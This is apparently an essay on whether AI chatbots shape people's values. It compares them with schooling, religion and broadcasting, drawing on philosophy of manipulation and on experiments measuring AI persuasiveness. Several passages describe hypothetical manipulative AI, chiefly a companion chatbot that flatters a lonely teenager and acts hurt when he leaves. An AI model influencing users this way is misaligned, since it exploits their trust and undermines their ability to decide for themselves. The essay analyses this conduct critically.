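A parent reaches a handful of children and decides what to teach them, often without much of a plan. Measuring the effect is difficult because parents also pass on genes. Behaviour geneticists deal with this by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are much more alike, genes probably matter, and if fraternal twins are almost as alike, the home probably does. The simplest estimate of how much of the difference between people comes from the shared home is

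$$c^2 = 2r_F - r_I$$

where r_F and r_I are the correlations between fraternal and between identical twins.

Twin studies have generally found that the home has a strong effect on how religious adolescents are and a weaker one after they leave, when genetic differences and their own experiences count for more. As a hypothetical example, if the religiousness of teenage twins correlates at 0.6 for fraternal pairs and 0.7 for identical pairs, the shared home accounts for half of the differences between teenagers. If the correlations at age 35 are 0.4 and 0.6, the home's share has dropped to a fifth. Studies of political attitudes show a broadly similar pattern.

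Adopted children usually grow up with parents they are not related to, so adoption studies help separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. They suggest that some parental influence on politics lasts well into adulthood. Upbringing also affects which religion people belong to much more than it affects how devout they are.

The twin method assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in the ways that matter, which critics dispute. It also detects only influences that differ between homes. In a town where every family goes to Mass, the home will explain almost none of the differences in attendance, even though upbringing may be the main reason people go. A study of chatbots could miss an influence in the same way. If every popular model encouraged ambition, comparing users of different models would show no effect.

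### Existing beliefs and rival influences

Nazi schooling had the most effect where antisemitism was already common. Before 1914, several German parties campaigned on little except hostility to Jews, and Voigtländer and Voth compared these parties' local results with the later surveys. They estimated that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points in towns where the parties had won no votes, and by about 12 points where they had won a fifth of the vote. The local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members explained none of the additional antisemitism.

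Sokol (2015) quotes Voth as saying that indoctrination has to be compatible with "something people already believe". That is a little too strong, because the effect was still 4 points in towns without such a history. It is safer to say that existing beliefs roughly tripled the effect.

In Rwanda, listeners' existing beliefs limited the drama's influence. The writers wanted listeners to accept that mass violence develops in stages, but many had lived through the genocide and remembered it differently. One said that it had fallen on them "like a sudden rain". Sixteen hours of drama were not enough to override such memories. Ana, who watched her mother turn down a promotion for the family's sake, might similarly resist a chatbot that kept telling her what people give up by making such choices.

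The evidence that rival influences also protect people is more mixed. A former member of the Hitler Youth later wrote that children had no chance unless their parents dared to oppose the regime, which few did. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) presents evidence that parents passed antisemitic attitudes to their children, so families could also reinforce what the schools taught. The Chinese students could read other views online, but Cantoni and colleagues found that the textbooks had much the same effect on students who followed foreign media as on those who did not. Three years of lessons before a decisive exam may outweigh a good deal of browsing.

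So the claim that ordinary influences keep each other in check holds only for societies in which parents, churches and newspapers disagree and are free to say so. It was hardly true of Germany in 1938. AI has few such checks to weaken in societies where these rival influences were never free to speak.

### Years of exposure and ten-minute experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion last minutes, and their effects can look far larger than those of schools. The table includes Rahman and colleagues' chatbot conversations for comparison.

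| Influence | Exposure | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schooling and youth groups | Up to about nine school years | More than 50 years later | d of about 0.3 |
| Chinese politics textbooks | Three years | About one to four years later | d of about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| *New Dawn* in Rwanda | About 16 hours over a year | At the end of the year | Chance of advising marriage within the group down from 50% to about 40% |
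| Chatbot conversation | One session | During the session | d of 0.37 to 0.51, mostly gone by the next task |

The d values can't be taken at face value, since they would mean, absurdly, that a single chat changes people more than a Nazi childhood did. The most obvious reason is that researchers questioned the chatbot users almost at once, but the Germans only after five decades in which other experiences could have weakened the effect.

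The comparison groups also differ. Chinese students who missed the new textbooks still had three years of political education from the old ones, so the study measured the difference between the two curricula, not the full effect of either. In laboratory studies, the control group often gets nothing relevant.

Experiments also leave out much of the social setting in which people ordinarily encounter an influence. Participants pay attention because that is their task, and no friends or relatives are there to disagree with the message. Paluck makes this criticism of laboratory research on the media, citing evidence that talking to other people can cancel the effect of a message's framing. She adds that long exposure can make an audience either bored or loyal, and a ten-minute experiment cannot show which.

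It is tempting to multiply the short effect by the number of conversations people have. Suppose each conversation shifts someone by an amount δ, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many conversations the total levels off at

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - r}$$

If δ is 0.4 standard deviations and 5% survives, the total is about 0.42, hardly more than after the first conversation. If 90% survives, the total is 4, about eight times the largest effect in the table. That is not credible, since repeated messages presumably lose some of their force. The prediction depends almost entirely on r, which is very hard to estimate from a single session. The fading that Rahman and colleagues observed suggests that r is low, but the half-hour exercise still had an effect four weeks later, so brief interventions do not always wear off so quickly.

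Short experiments do have the advantage of randomly assigning who gets the influence. Of the school and broadcasting studies, only the Rwandan one did this. A fair comparison would apply Paluck's design to chatbots, randomly assigning some people to use them for advice for a year and others not to, and would question both groups again long after the year ended.

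## When it is acceptable to shape another person's values

Even an exact measurement of how far chatbots change people's values would not show whether changing them was wrong. Judging that requires a standard that does not assume the answer, as we would if we defined all influence by machines as illegitimate, or whatever parents normally do as legitimate. A fair standard must apply the same criteria to a priest and a chatbot.

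### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's The Value Change Problem proposes judging the process by which values change rather than whether the new values are good, because a change in values also changes the standpoint from which people judge it. If a chatbot made Ana more ambitious, she might be glad afterwards even though the prospect would have dismayed her before, and it is not obvious which judgment should prevail. The earlier and later Ana could still agree on how the change came about. Ammann's term for this standard, "legitimacy", comes from political philosophy, where it concerns such things as how a government came to power rather than how good its policies are.

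Her test is how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She applies it to three people who come to love jazz, an outcome hardly anyone would object to in itself.

Ammann discusses the case of Daniel, who dozed off at a jazz concert a friend took him to but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, though he could give up at any point, and gradually comes to love the music. Ammann says Daniel had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that rests on a value he could only partly grasp at the time.

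In Ammann's example, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. She may go to the first few meetings freely, but the cult then exploits her psychology in ways that leave her little power to change course. Ammann thinks most people would agree that this change in her values is illegitimate.

Finley had no particular view of jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, they were going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley wasn't following up an existing interest, the company chose the videos more to raise revenue than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such feeds can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann also worries about systems that change the tastes they set out to predict. On the other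 hand, Finley wasn't drugged and could close the app much more easily than someone could leave a cult.

The missing inkling probably doesn't matter much, because many ordinary tastes begin by accident. If Finley had picked up jazz from a flatmate who played it every evening, few people would see a problem. The substitution test therefore suggests that the problem lies in the company's incentives and the compulsive watching, because we would also worry about a flatmate who took money from a record label and kept finding reasons for Finley not to go out.

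Ammann describes her standard as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, which are the hardest cases for it. A four-year-old can't direct her own upbringing or stop it, so on a strict reading nearly everything parents teach small children would be illegitimate. A looser reading, which requires only that the child can revise her values later, would allow much more, perhaps including much of what AI does.

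Adults also sometimes give up control on purpose. One reader compared this to crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous, and argued that a change can be acceptable even if nobody could have corrected its course. Ammann acknowledged the argument's appeal and accepted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She still prefers to keep the standard because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

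### What makes an influence manipulative

Elsa's case seems clear largely because the cult manipulates her. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories of manipulation into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as well as its reputation suggests. Taken literally, the idea excludes guilt trips and nagging, because people consciously think about them, often at length. If we loosen it to cover any influence that is not strictly rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview and health campaigns that show graphic pictures of what smoking does.

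Manipulation is often open, as Klenk (2021) points out in *(Online) manipulation*. In one of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, and she cancels anyway. Her case counts against a popular view in writing about technology, that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition does seem to fit the chatbot whose answer to Ana quietly favoured her career.

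Klenk also objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator once the customer sees through him, even though his behavior hasn't changed. Governments that accepted it could also conclude that the remedy is to teach the public to be more alert, which is usually easier politically than restraining the companies.

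On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, or too much attention to something that matters less. Four paragraphs on salary and one on Ana's partner could be an example of the last, depending on how much attention her partner deserved. Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a state is faulty. Some count only states that the manipulator regards as faulty, so a model with no opinion on the matter cannot manipulate Ana. Others count states that really are faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks, so the model can manipulate her even without an opinion.

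Neither view accounts well for sulking or nagging, which need not deceive anyone. These are forms of pressure. A doctor applies similar pressure when he lets a patient see how upset he will be if she refuses a drug, as would a companion chatbot that acted hurt whenever its user wanted to log off. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that some manipulation takes this form, so the encyclopedia treats pressure as at most part of a theory of manipulation.

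Klenk's own proposal concerns what manipulators fail to care about. In slightly simplified form, M manipulates S if and only if

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may give good reasons, but only because they happen to work. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, speaks of indifference instead. He also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function, which software can have without intending anything. YouTube's recommender, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. Its choice of the next video isn't explained by any effort to show viewers why they have reason to watch it, so on Klenk's account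 it manipulates them even if nobody at the company meant it to.

Klenk's account best suits a comparison between people and machines, but it also counts parents of small children as manipulators, since they often use whatever works to get a child to put on a coat. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. His definition therefore identifies which influences need a justification, but not which of them have one. He also concedes that it could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

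Whether the chatbot manipulates Ana would then depend on why it answers as it does. The aim of setting out the considerations that bear on her choice at least partly explains the answer if its developers trained it to do that, but not if they trained it only to please people like her. Either model could produce the same five paragraphs, so Ana cannot tell which one she is using by reading them more closely. She has a similar problem with a charming friend, though she has probably known the friend longer and so has more evidence of the friend's motives.

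The encyclopedia lists other ways to apply the idea of manipulation to machines. One could insist that manipulation requires intent, so that software never manipulates anyone, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who took too little care. The choice matters less for judging an influence than it may seem, because Ana's interests are the same whichever word we use.

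### Whether manipulation takes away autonomy

Critics of AI often rely on the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, people's capacity to run their own lives. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that this explains much. She argues that manipulated people still make choices, and that manipulators usually count on this. She also argues that a self-governing person would not refuse all manipulation, because a good deal of it is harmless or even valuable. Her best-known example is falling in love, which tends to involve some calculated charm on both sides. Robert Noggle similarly observes in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that people who would never steal from their friends often manipulate them.

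Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that someone with false information, or under constant pressure, is less able to achieve what she has decided on, and that this is a loss of autonomy even if the decision was hers. They can also say that the manipulation that lovers would agree to is not the wrongful kind. In a harder case for them, a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This supports her autonomy overall, yet it would still have been better for the friend to find another way, which suggests that autonomy does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong.

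Buss herself thinks that manipulators fail to treat people as equals. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) quotes her as writing that the manipulator treats the other person as "a character in his plot". If she is right, the charge that AI undermines autonomy is weaker than it sounds, since Ana will make up her own mind whatever the chatbot tells her. The complaint would have to be about harm or disrespect. It is unclear whether a language model can disrespect anyone, but a company can disrespect its users by treating their ambitions as something to adjust.

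Honest argument can also wrong people, even when it meets the deliberately demanding conditions that Mitchell and Douglas set for rational persuasion. Under those conditions, the persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons for it, succeeds because the other person recognises those reasons, and intends all of this.

They imagine Daphne, who knows that the local shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She never says it is open, but tells him that today is a weekday, that the current time is within the hours posted in the window, and that none of the regulars has mentioned a closure. Each statement is true and would normally be good evidence that the shop is open. Charles reasons well from what she chose to tell him, and as a result he walks to a closed shop.

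Another of their cases concerns standing, or whether it is one's place to persuade. Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and does not know what to do. Alice, who barely knows her, forcefully presents excellent arguments for one option before Bertha has had time to think. Although Alice tells no lies, she is intruding, and she implies that Bertha could not have worked things out for herself. A chatbot usually has better standing than Alice because people ask it for advice. But an assistant that raised the subject of moving before Ana had begun to consider it would be closer to Alice, however good its reasons.

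### Children, indoctrination and the open future

These standards were made largely for adults, who already have values and can weigh reasons. Children cannot weigh reasons at first, so anyone who teaches them has to instil some values before they can understand the reasons for them. Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish education from indoctrination by what teachers teach, how they teach it, what they aim to achieve, and how the pupil turns out.

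The effect on the pupil seems the most useful test for indoctrination here. Nobody minds that children learn multiplication tables by rote, because they can check the tables later and would drop them if they were wrong. An indoctrinated pupil no longer responds to reasons against a view. China's textbook reform looks like indoctrination if we judge it by its aim, since the government listed the attitudes it wanted. We cannot judge it by its effect on pupils, because Cantoni and colleagues measured what students believed but not how ready they were to reconsider it.

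Joel Feinberg's "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) is the best-known account of what adults owe children when shaping their values. A child cannot yet exercise some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, but her parents can violate them in advance by leaving her nothing to choose when she grows up. Feinberg said that adults hold such rights in trust for the child. One of his examples was Amish parents who took their children out of school at about 14. He worried that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others.

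No upbringing can keep every future open, however. A child who tries a new hobby each term will probably never be a concert violinist, and one whose parents present every religion with polite detachment may never know what it is like to grow up in one. It is more workable to ask that adults leave a child with a reasonable range of lives to choose from and the ability to question what they taught her. This also fixes the problem with the relaxed reading of Ammann's standard. A four-year-old cannot redirect her upbringing, but her parents can raise her so that she will be able to at 18.

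Many religious homes seem to meet that demand, whether or not they intend to. In twin studies, the home's effect on people's devoutness weakens once they leave. The same demand would apply to a companion chatbot that a seven-year-old talked to every evening. We would care much more about whether it encouraged her to make other friends and to disagree with it than about whether its opinions were right.

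### From engineered desires to an ordinary childhood

All of this assumes that we can tell a suspicious origin of someone's values from a normal one. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has an argument about free will that makes this difficult. Compatibilists hold that people can deserve blame for what they do even if all of it follows inevitably from causes that were in place before their birth. Pereboom tries to refute this with four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders someone named White.

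Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes the first case in full. Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish than it would otherwise have been, knowing that he will therefore decide to kill. Plum is otherwise fairly normal. He is often selfish anyway, approves of his own desire, and would have held back if his reasons had been different. The desire is also resistible. Pereboom supposes that the scientists add exactly 15 units of selfishness, but that 16 would have been needed to make Plum decide to kill if a good journal had just accepted one of his papers.

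*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) summarises the remaining versions, each less strange than the one before. In the second, scientists program Plum at the start of his life. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies in him. In the fourth, nobody manipulates him, and he acquires them in the ordinary way in a world where everything has prior causes. Most people feel that Plum is not to blame in the first version. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring versions differ in any way that matters to blame, so Plum is not to blame in the fourth either, and neither is anyone else in such a world.

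*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) gives a milder example that connects more clearly to values. A professor wants a talented student named Beth to spend all her time studying. When he fails to convince her, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find she no longer wants to go on a camping trip. She weighs the reasons and stays in to work.

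We can apply Pereboom's steps to Beth by replacing the neuroscientists with ambitious parents who shape her from infancy, then with a town where everyone admires good marks, and finally with a childhood that nobody planned. In each case she ends up with the same values and did not choose them. If the brainwashing is objectionable because Beth did not choose what to care about, then everyone's values are equally suspect. This is a much more threatening form of the first premise of the objection about AI, that nobody's values are self-made.

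But the argument concerns blame for what Plum does, not whether it was acceptable to press the button. Pereboom still thinks that some actions are bad and that it makes sense to urge people not to do them, even if nobody strictly deserves blame. So someone who agrees with him about blame can still condemn Beth's professor and not her parents. He also grants that a compatibilist with the opposite intuitions is not being irrational. The argument does show that the professor's conduct, or a chatbot's, cannot be wrong simply because the person influenced didn't choose her values.

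### Whether a person's history makes the difference

Alfred Mele, another philosopher, thinks it often does. He describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people. When Chuck was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some reservations, which he deliberately worked to get rid of. Sweet Sally went to bed as one of the gentlest people on Earth. During the night, psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him.

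Chuck and Sweet Sally now have much the same values and can reason equally well, yet many people blame only Chuck, so the difference must lie in how they came to be that way. One explanation, which De Marco calls a bypassing view, is that Sweet Sally, like Beth, got her values in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. A child whose parents teach her to work hard has fewer such capacities to bypass, and her parents have to deal with more of them as she grows.

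It does not seem to matter whether anyone intended the change. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who starts out as sweet as Sweet Sally and undergoes the same change, but from a freak electromagnetic storm over her house instead of the psychologists' intervention. People who excuse Sweet Sally will probably excuse Natalie too. So if a model changed Ana's priorities by bypassing her judgment, the fact that the bias came from its training text and nobody wanted it would be no defence. Some philosophers, however, think the manipulator is what matters, and for them an accidental bias would be a different and perhaps lesser problem.

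Mele's approach is weakest at the very beginning of life. In one of his cases, a goddess named Diana creates a zygote and arranges its makeup so that the person it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing 30 years later. Diana does not bypass any capacity of Ernie's, because he does not exist yet. Many people still feel that something is wrong. Jürgen Habermas thought that children can at least answer back to their parents, but it is doubtful that Ernie could answer back to Diana.

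A history test therefore protects adults from AI better than it protects children. Ana, who has had her values for decades, could use it to object to any system that replaced them without her knowledge. The test offers little protection to a child who has talked to the same AI companion since she learned to speak, because she has no earlier values for it to override. Protecting her requires something like Feinberg's right to an open future.

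Other philosophers accept the parallel but draw the opposite conclusion from Pereboom's. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends only on the person's state of mind around the time of acting, wherever it came from. Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum and works backwards. He says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and if the steps between the cases make no difference, she should be equally undecided about the Plum with the button. He adds that people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some religious converts and new parents report, and we still treat them as responsible.

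McKenna's reversal resembles the argument that AI adds nothing new, since both start from an ordinary case we accept and apply the same verdict to the disputed one. But McKenna's argument supports a more limited conclusion. If he is right, Ana could not excuse leaving her partner by saying that a chatbot had made her ambitious, though the company might still have wronged her. When an older brother trains a boy to break into houses, we may blame the boy for the burglary and the brother for the training. Even McKenna has allowed that people like Beth are responsible for less, because they are not responsible for the characters they act from.

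### A catechism class, an advertisement, a cult and a chatbot

The two questions easiest to apply to different kinds of influence are Ammann's, about who can redirect the change, and Klenk's, about whether the influence is meant to show people reasons. The rough answers below are for typical examples of four influences.

| Influence | Can the person stop or redirect it? | Does it aim to show them reasons? |
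|---|---|---|
| Catechism class | Hardly, for a child; more so for a teenager | Depends on the teacher |
| Television advertisement | Easily | Seldom |
| Cult | With great difficulty | Only where reasons happen to work |
| Chatbot asked for advice | Easily, if they notice anything to redirect | Depends on its training |

A catechism class does badly on the first question, since a nine-year-old goes because her parents send her. Whether it is acceptable then depends largely on how it is taught. One teacher explains what believers find convincing, tolerates awkward questions, and accepts that some of the class will decline confirmation at 15. Another has the children recite answers and tells them what happens to doubters. Both teach the same doctrines, but only the second is plainly trying to stop the children from deciding for themselves later.

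Advertising is the opposite case. Viewers can mute it or leave the room, but Klenk would call most of it manipulative, because its function is to sell things by whatever means work. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. But the encyclopedia cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate what advertising can do. An adult who can easily ignore a weak influence has little to complain about, but the same isn't true of a six-year-old who does not yet understand what an advertisement is for.

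The cult fails both questions, and would fail them even if it taught something as harmless as jazz. Some intense groups that outsiders call cults are different from Elsa's. A strict monastery asks novices to give up their property, family life and most of their time, but it usually makes them wait years before taking final vows, and they can leave during that time.

Ana's chatbot does better than the catechism class in some ways. She started the conversation, she can end it, and she can ask for the case for staying, which she will probably get within seconds. But she has to know something is missing before she can ask for it. If the chatbot mentioned that it had said far more about her career than about her partner, she could correct for that. A companion chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager and acts hurt when he goes out with friends is much closer to the cult, although it may run on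 the same model.

Some catechism classes shape values in acceptable ways and others don't, and the same is true of chatbots. AI influence therefore can't be condemned as such, but it doesn't follow that AI changes nothing. A technology that is harmless in many of its uses can still shift the balance toward unacceptable influence if its typical features make influence harder to notice or redirect, or give whoever exerts it less reason to care whether people see the reasons. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to humans. One worry behind this argument is that language models could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, which concerns how many people the influence reaches rather than what it does to each of them.

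## Whether scale makes the difference

People who say that AI shapes values on an unprecedented scale may mean that it reaches more people than older influences did, reaches each of them more often, changes its message faster, or pushes everyone in the same direction. An influence can be large in one of these respects and small in another. A parish priest speaks to a few hundred people every week for decades, while a hit film reaches a hundred million people once.

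Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that the most widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message that many people see therefore usually has more total effect than a highly persuasive one that few see. By this argument, a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users deserves attention even if each conversation has very little effect.

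People have also taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in about two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company can update its chatbot and, within days, change the answers all its users get, whereas China needed about six years to get its new politics textbooks into almost every province. That leaves parents, schools and critics less time to notice a bias, though the company can also correct one much faster than a ministry can reprint a textbook.

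The direction in which AI pushes its users' values can affect a society's eventual values much more than the number of users does, though direction gets less attention.

### What a million pushes add up to

Suppose that each of n people gets a push of size s, either toward ambition or toward care for others. If each push is equally likely to go either way and nothing connects one push with another, they mostly cancel out. The average person's values then typically move by about

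$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If all the pushes go the same way, the average moves by s, however large n is. For a million people and pushes of 0.4 standard deviations, the average moves by about 0.0004 if the pushes go in independent random directions and by 0.4 if they all go the same way. The second shift is a thousand times larger, although the number of people and the strength of each push are the same.

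Real influences lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's pushes, from 0 for unconnected pushes to 1 for identical ones, the typical movement of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a million people and a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about a tenth of s, which is a hundred times more than uncorrelated pushes would produce. Only a slight hidden lean is needed for that correlation, one that sends 55 people one way for every 45 it sends the other. Adding more people makes the random part of the pushes cancel more completely but does not reduce the shared part, so the effect on a society depends on correlation as well as reach.

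Suppose a million people face Ana's choice, half of them would take the job, and the choice depends only on how they weigh career against partner. Random pushes of 0.4 would change many individual decisions, but about 500,000 people would still take the job. If the weights follow a bell curve, pushes of the same size toward ambition would raise that number to about 655,000.

Each person's values move equally far whether or not the shifts are correlated across people. The complaint that a chatbot manipulates one person therefore doesn't depend on what it does to everyone else. The correlation matters for worries about society as a whole, such as the worry that a long reflection would start from values AI had already skewed.

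A shared influence also does not necessarily make people more alike. If everyone becomes more ambitious by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. Influences that varied randomly from person to person would make people slightly more different.

### Three models that pushed the same way

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on direction. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for three people who had posted real dilemmas online. One dilemma was close to Ana's. Another came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and the third from a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away from the younger sibling he cared for. All three set personal interests against obligations to others. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of the 57-item values questionnaire.

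Participants wrote the first and last pieces of advice without AI. Before the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, so the study compares talking with an AI to reading AI-written text.

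People who talked with a model shifted toward personal focus compared with those who only read (d = 0.51 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini). Most of this came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. On Schwartz's circle of values, the three groups moved in directions within about 10 degrees of each other. If each person had been pushed about this far but in a random direction, the average for a group of 50 would typically have moved by only about 0.06. By the next dilemma, the differences from the readers were close to zero.

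Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people had come to prioritize more similar values or give more similar advice. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but those conversations differed. By the last task, people in the chatbot groups varied less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but not in which values they ranked highest. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence. But AI could also push people's values in the same direction without making them more alike, and researchers who check only whether it makes people's writing more uniform would miss that.

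Participants' opinions of the models did not reveal the push either. They rated all three favourably, and their ratings did not predict who shifted.

Nobody in the experiment talked with another person, so it cannot show that AI's influence differs from a friend's. Talking with a friend for ten minutes about a stranger's job offer might also make achievement seem more important. The people who chatted also spent almost four minutes longer chatting than the others spent reading, and some of the shift may come from the extra thinking.

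A better test would add many human partners with the same instructions. A single partner would show how strongly a person can push, but not how much people differ in direction. If a hundred friends each push in a different direction, replacing them with one model raises the correlation even if the model is no more influential than the average friend. The replacement changes little if most friends, like the model, turn the conversation toward careers.

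In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the direction in which people's opinions changed depended on the position the researchers had assigned to the model. Sycophancy was nearly universal in those conversations, but it affected how people experienced them, not how far their opinions changed. This casts some doubt on the idea that sycophancy works against any shared direction by pushing each user further the way they already lean.

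A shift that fades this quickly could still affect a decision someone makes before it fades, but Rahman and colleagues measured participants' values and the advice they gave strangers, not what participants did in their own lives.

### Religions and broadcasters

World religions shaped the values of enormous numbers of people in similar ways long before computers. Christianity and Islam each have well over a billion followers, many of whom have prayed every day since early childhood. No chatbot has clearly overtaken them in reach and frequency combined. Television could be even more uniform, since Rede Globo broadcast the same episode to tens of millions of Brazilians on the same evening.

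The usual reply is that priests and teachers vary the message locally. One village priest preaches mostly about charity and the next about obedience, and a teacher who dislikes the official textbook hurries through it. This reply is partly right. Suppose a million believers belong to 2,000 parishes of 500 people, and each priest adds his own slant to the church's teaching. If the slants are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, moving the overall average by only about 2% of one priest's typical slant. The shared teaching does not cancel out at all. Local variation therefore protects a society on questions that a church leaves open, perhaps how much ambition is too much, but not on questions where its clergy agree.

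The evidence suggests that the shared part was considerable. The London School of Economics describes a study of 243,118 people in 88 countries who answered the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2019. People who shared a world religion were culturally more alike, both within and across countries, than people who did not. Preaching may not explain all of this, because people who share a religion often share other history too. Still, if local variation had cancelled most of what religions taught, it would be odd for such similarities to survive across borders.

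The reply hardly works for broadcasters. Families could argue about a novela, but Globo made the same one for every town. Globo's novelas also explain little of Brazil's fall in births, which shows that influence in a shared direction does not guarantee a large effect.

The combination of a shared direction with conversation is a better candidate for a difference in kind than huge reach or a shared direction alone, since neither of those is new. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with an AI persuades people more than reading a single message from one. In the past, reaching millions through conversation required many thousands of speakers, who inevitably differed in what they said. Missionaries with a catechism and canvassers with a script came closest to having the same conversation with everyone.

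Chatbots also vary their message, because they respond to what each user writes. But in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the replies varied less than one might expect. On a measure where identical texts score 1, a model's replies to different people about the same dilemma had an average similarity of almost 0.9, while the people's own messages scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The scripted question that opened every conversation probably accounts for some of this uniformity. These scores don't measure how much chatbots vary when people bring their own problems and history, or how closely rival companies' models resemble each other.

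### Whether AI persuades better than people do

If AI were also much more persuasive per conversation than a human, the reach and shared direction of its influence would matter more. Several experiments have compared the two directly, but they measured opinions, quiz answers or donations, not values.

Early results suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, which is practically zero. Results varied considerably between studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

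Two experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) supplied nearly half of the participants. In the first, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, and a three-minute video showed a teacher making a similar case. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. This is a fair test of chatbots against the methods campaigns use, but it doesn't compare them with a person who can answer back.

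*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with live human persuaders who were paid for success. People taking a ten-question quiz chatted with a partner who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. They gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than the humans overall.

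*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI has an advantage in persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters later got a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

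| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

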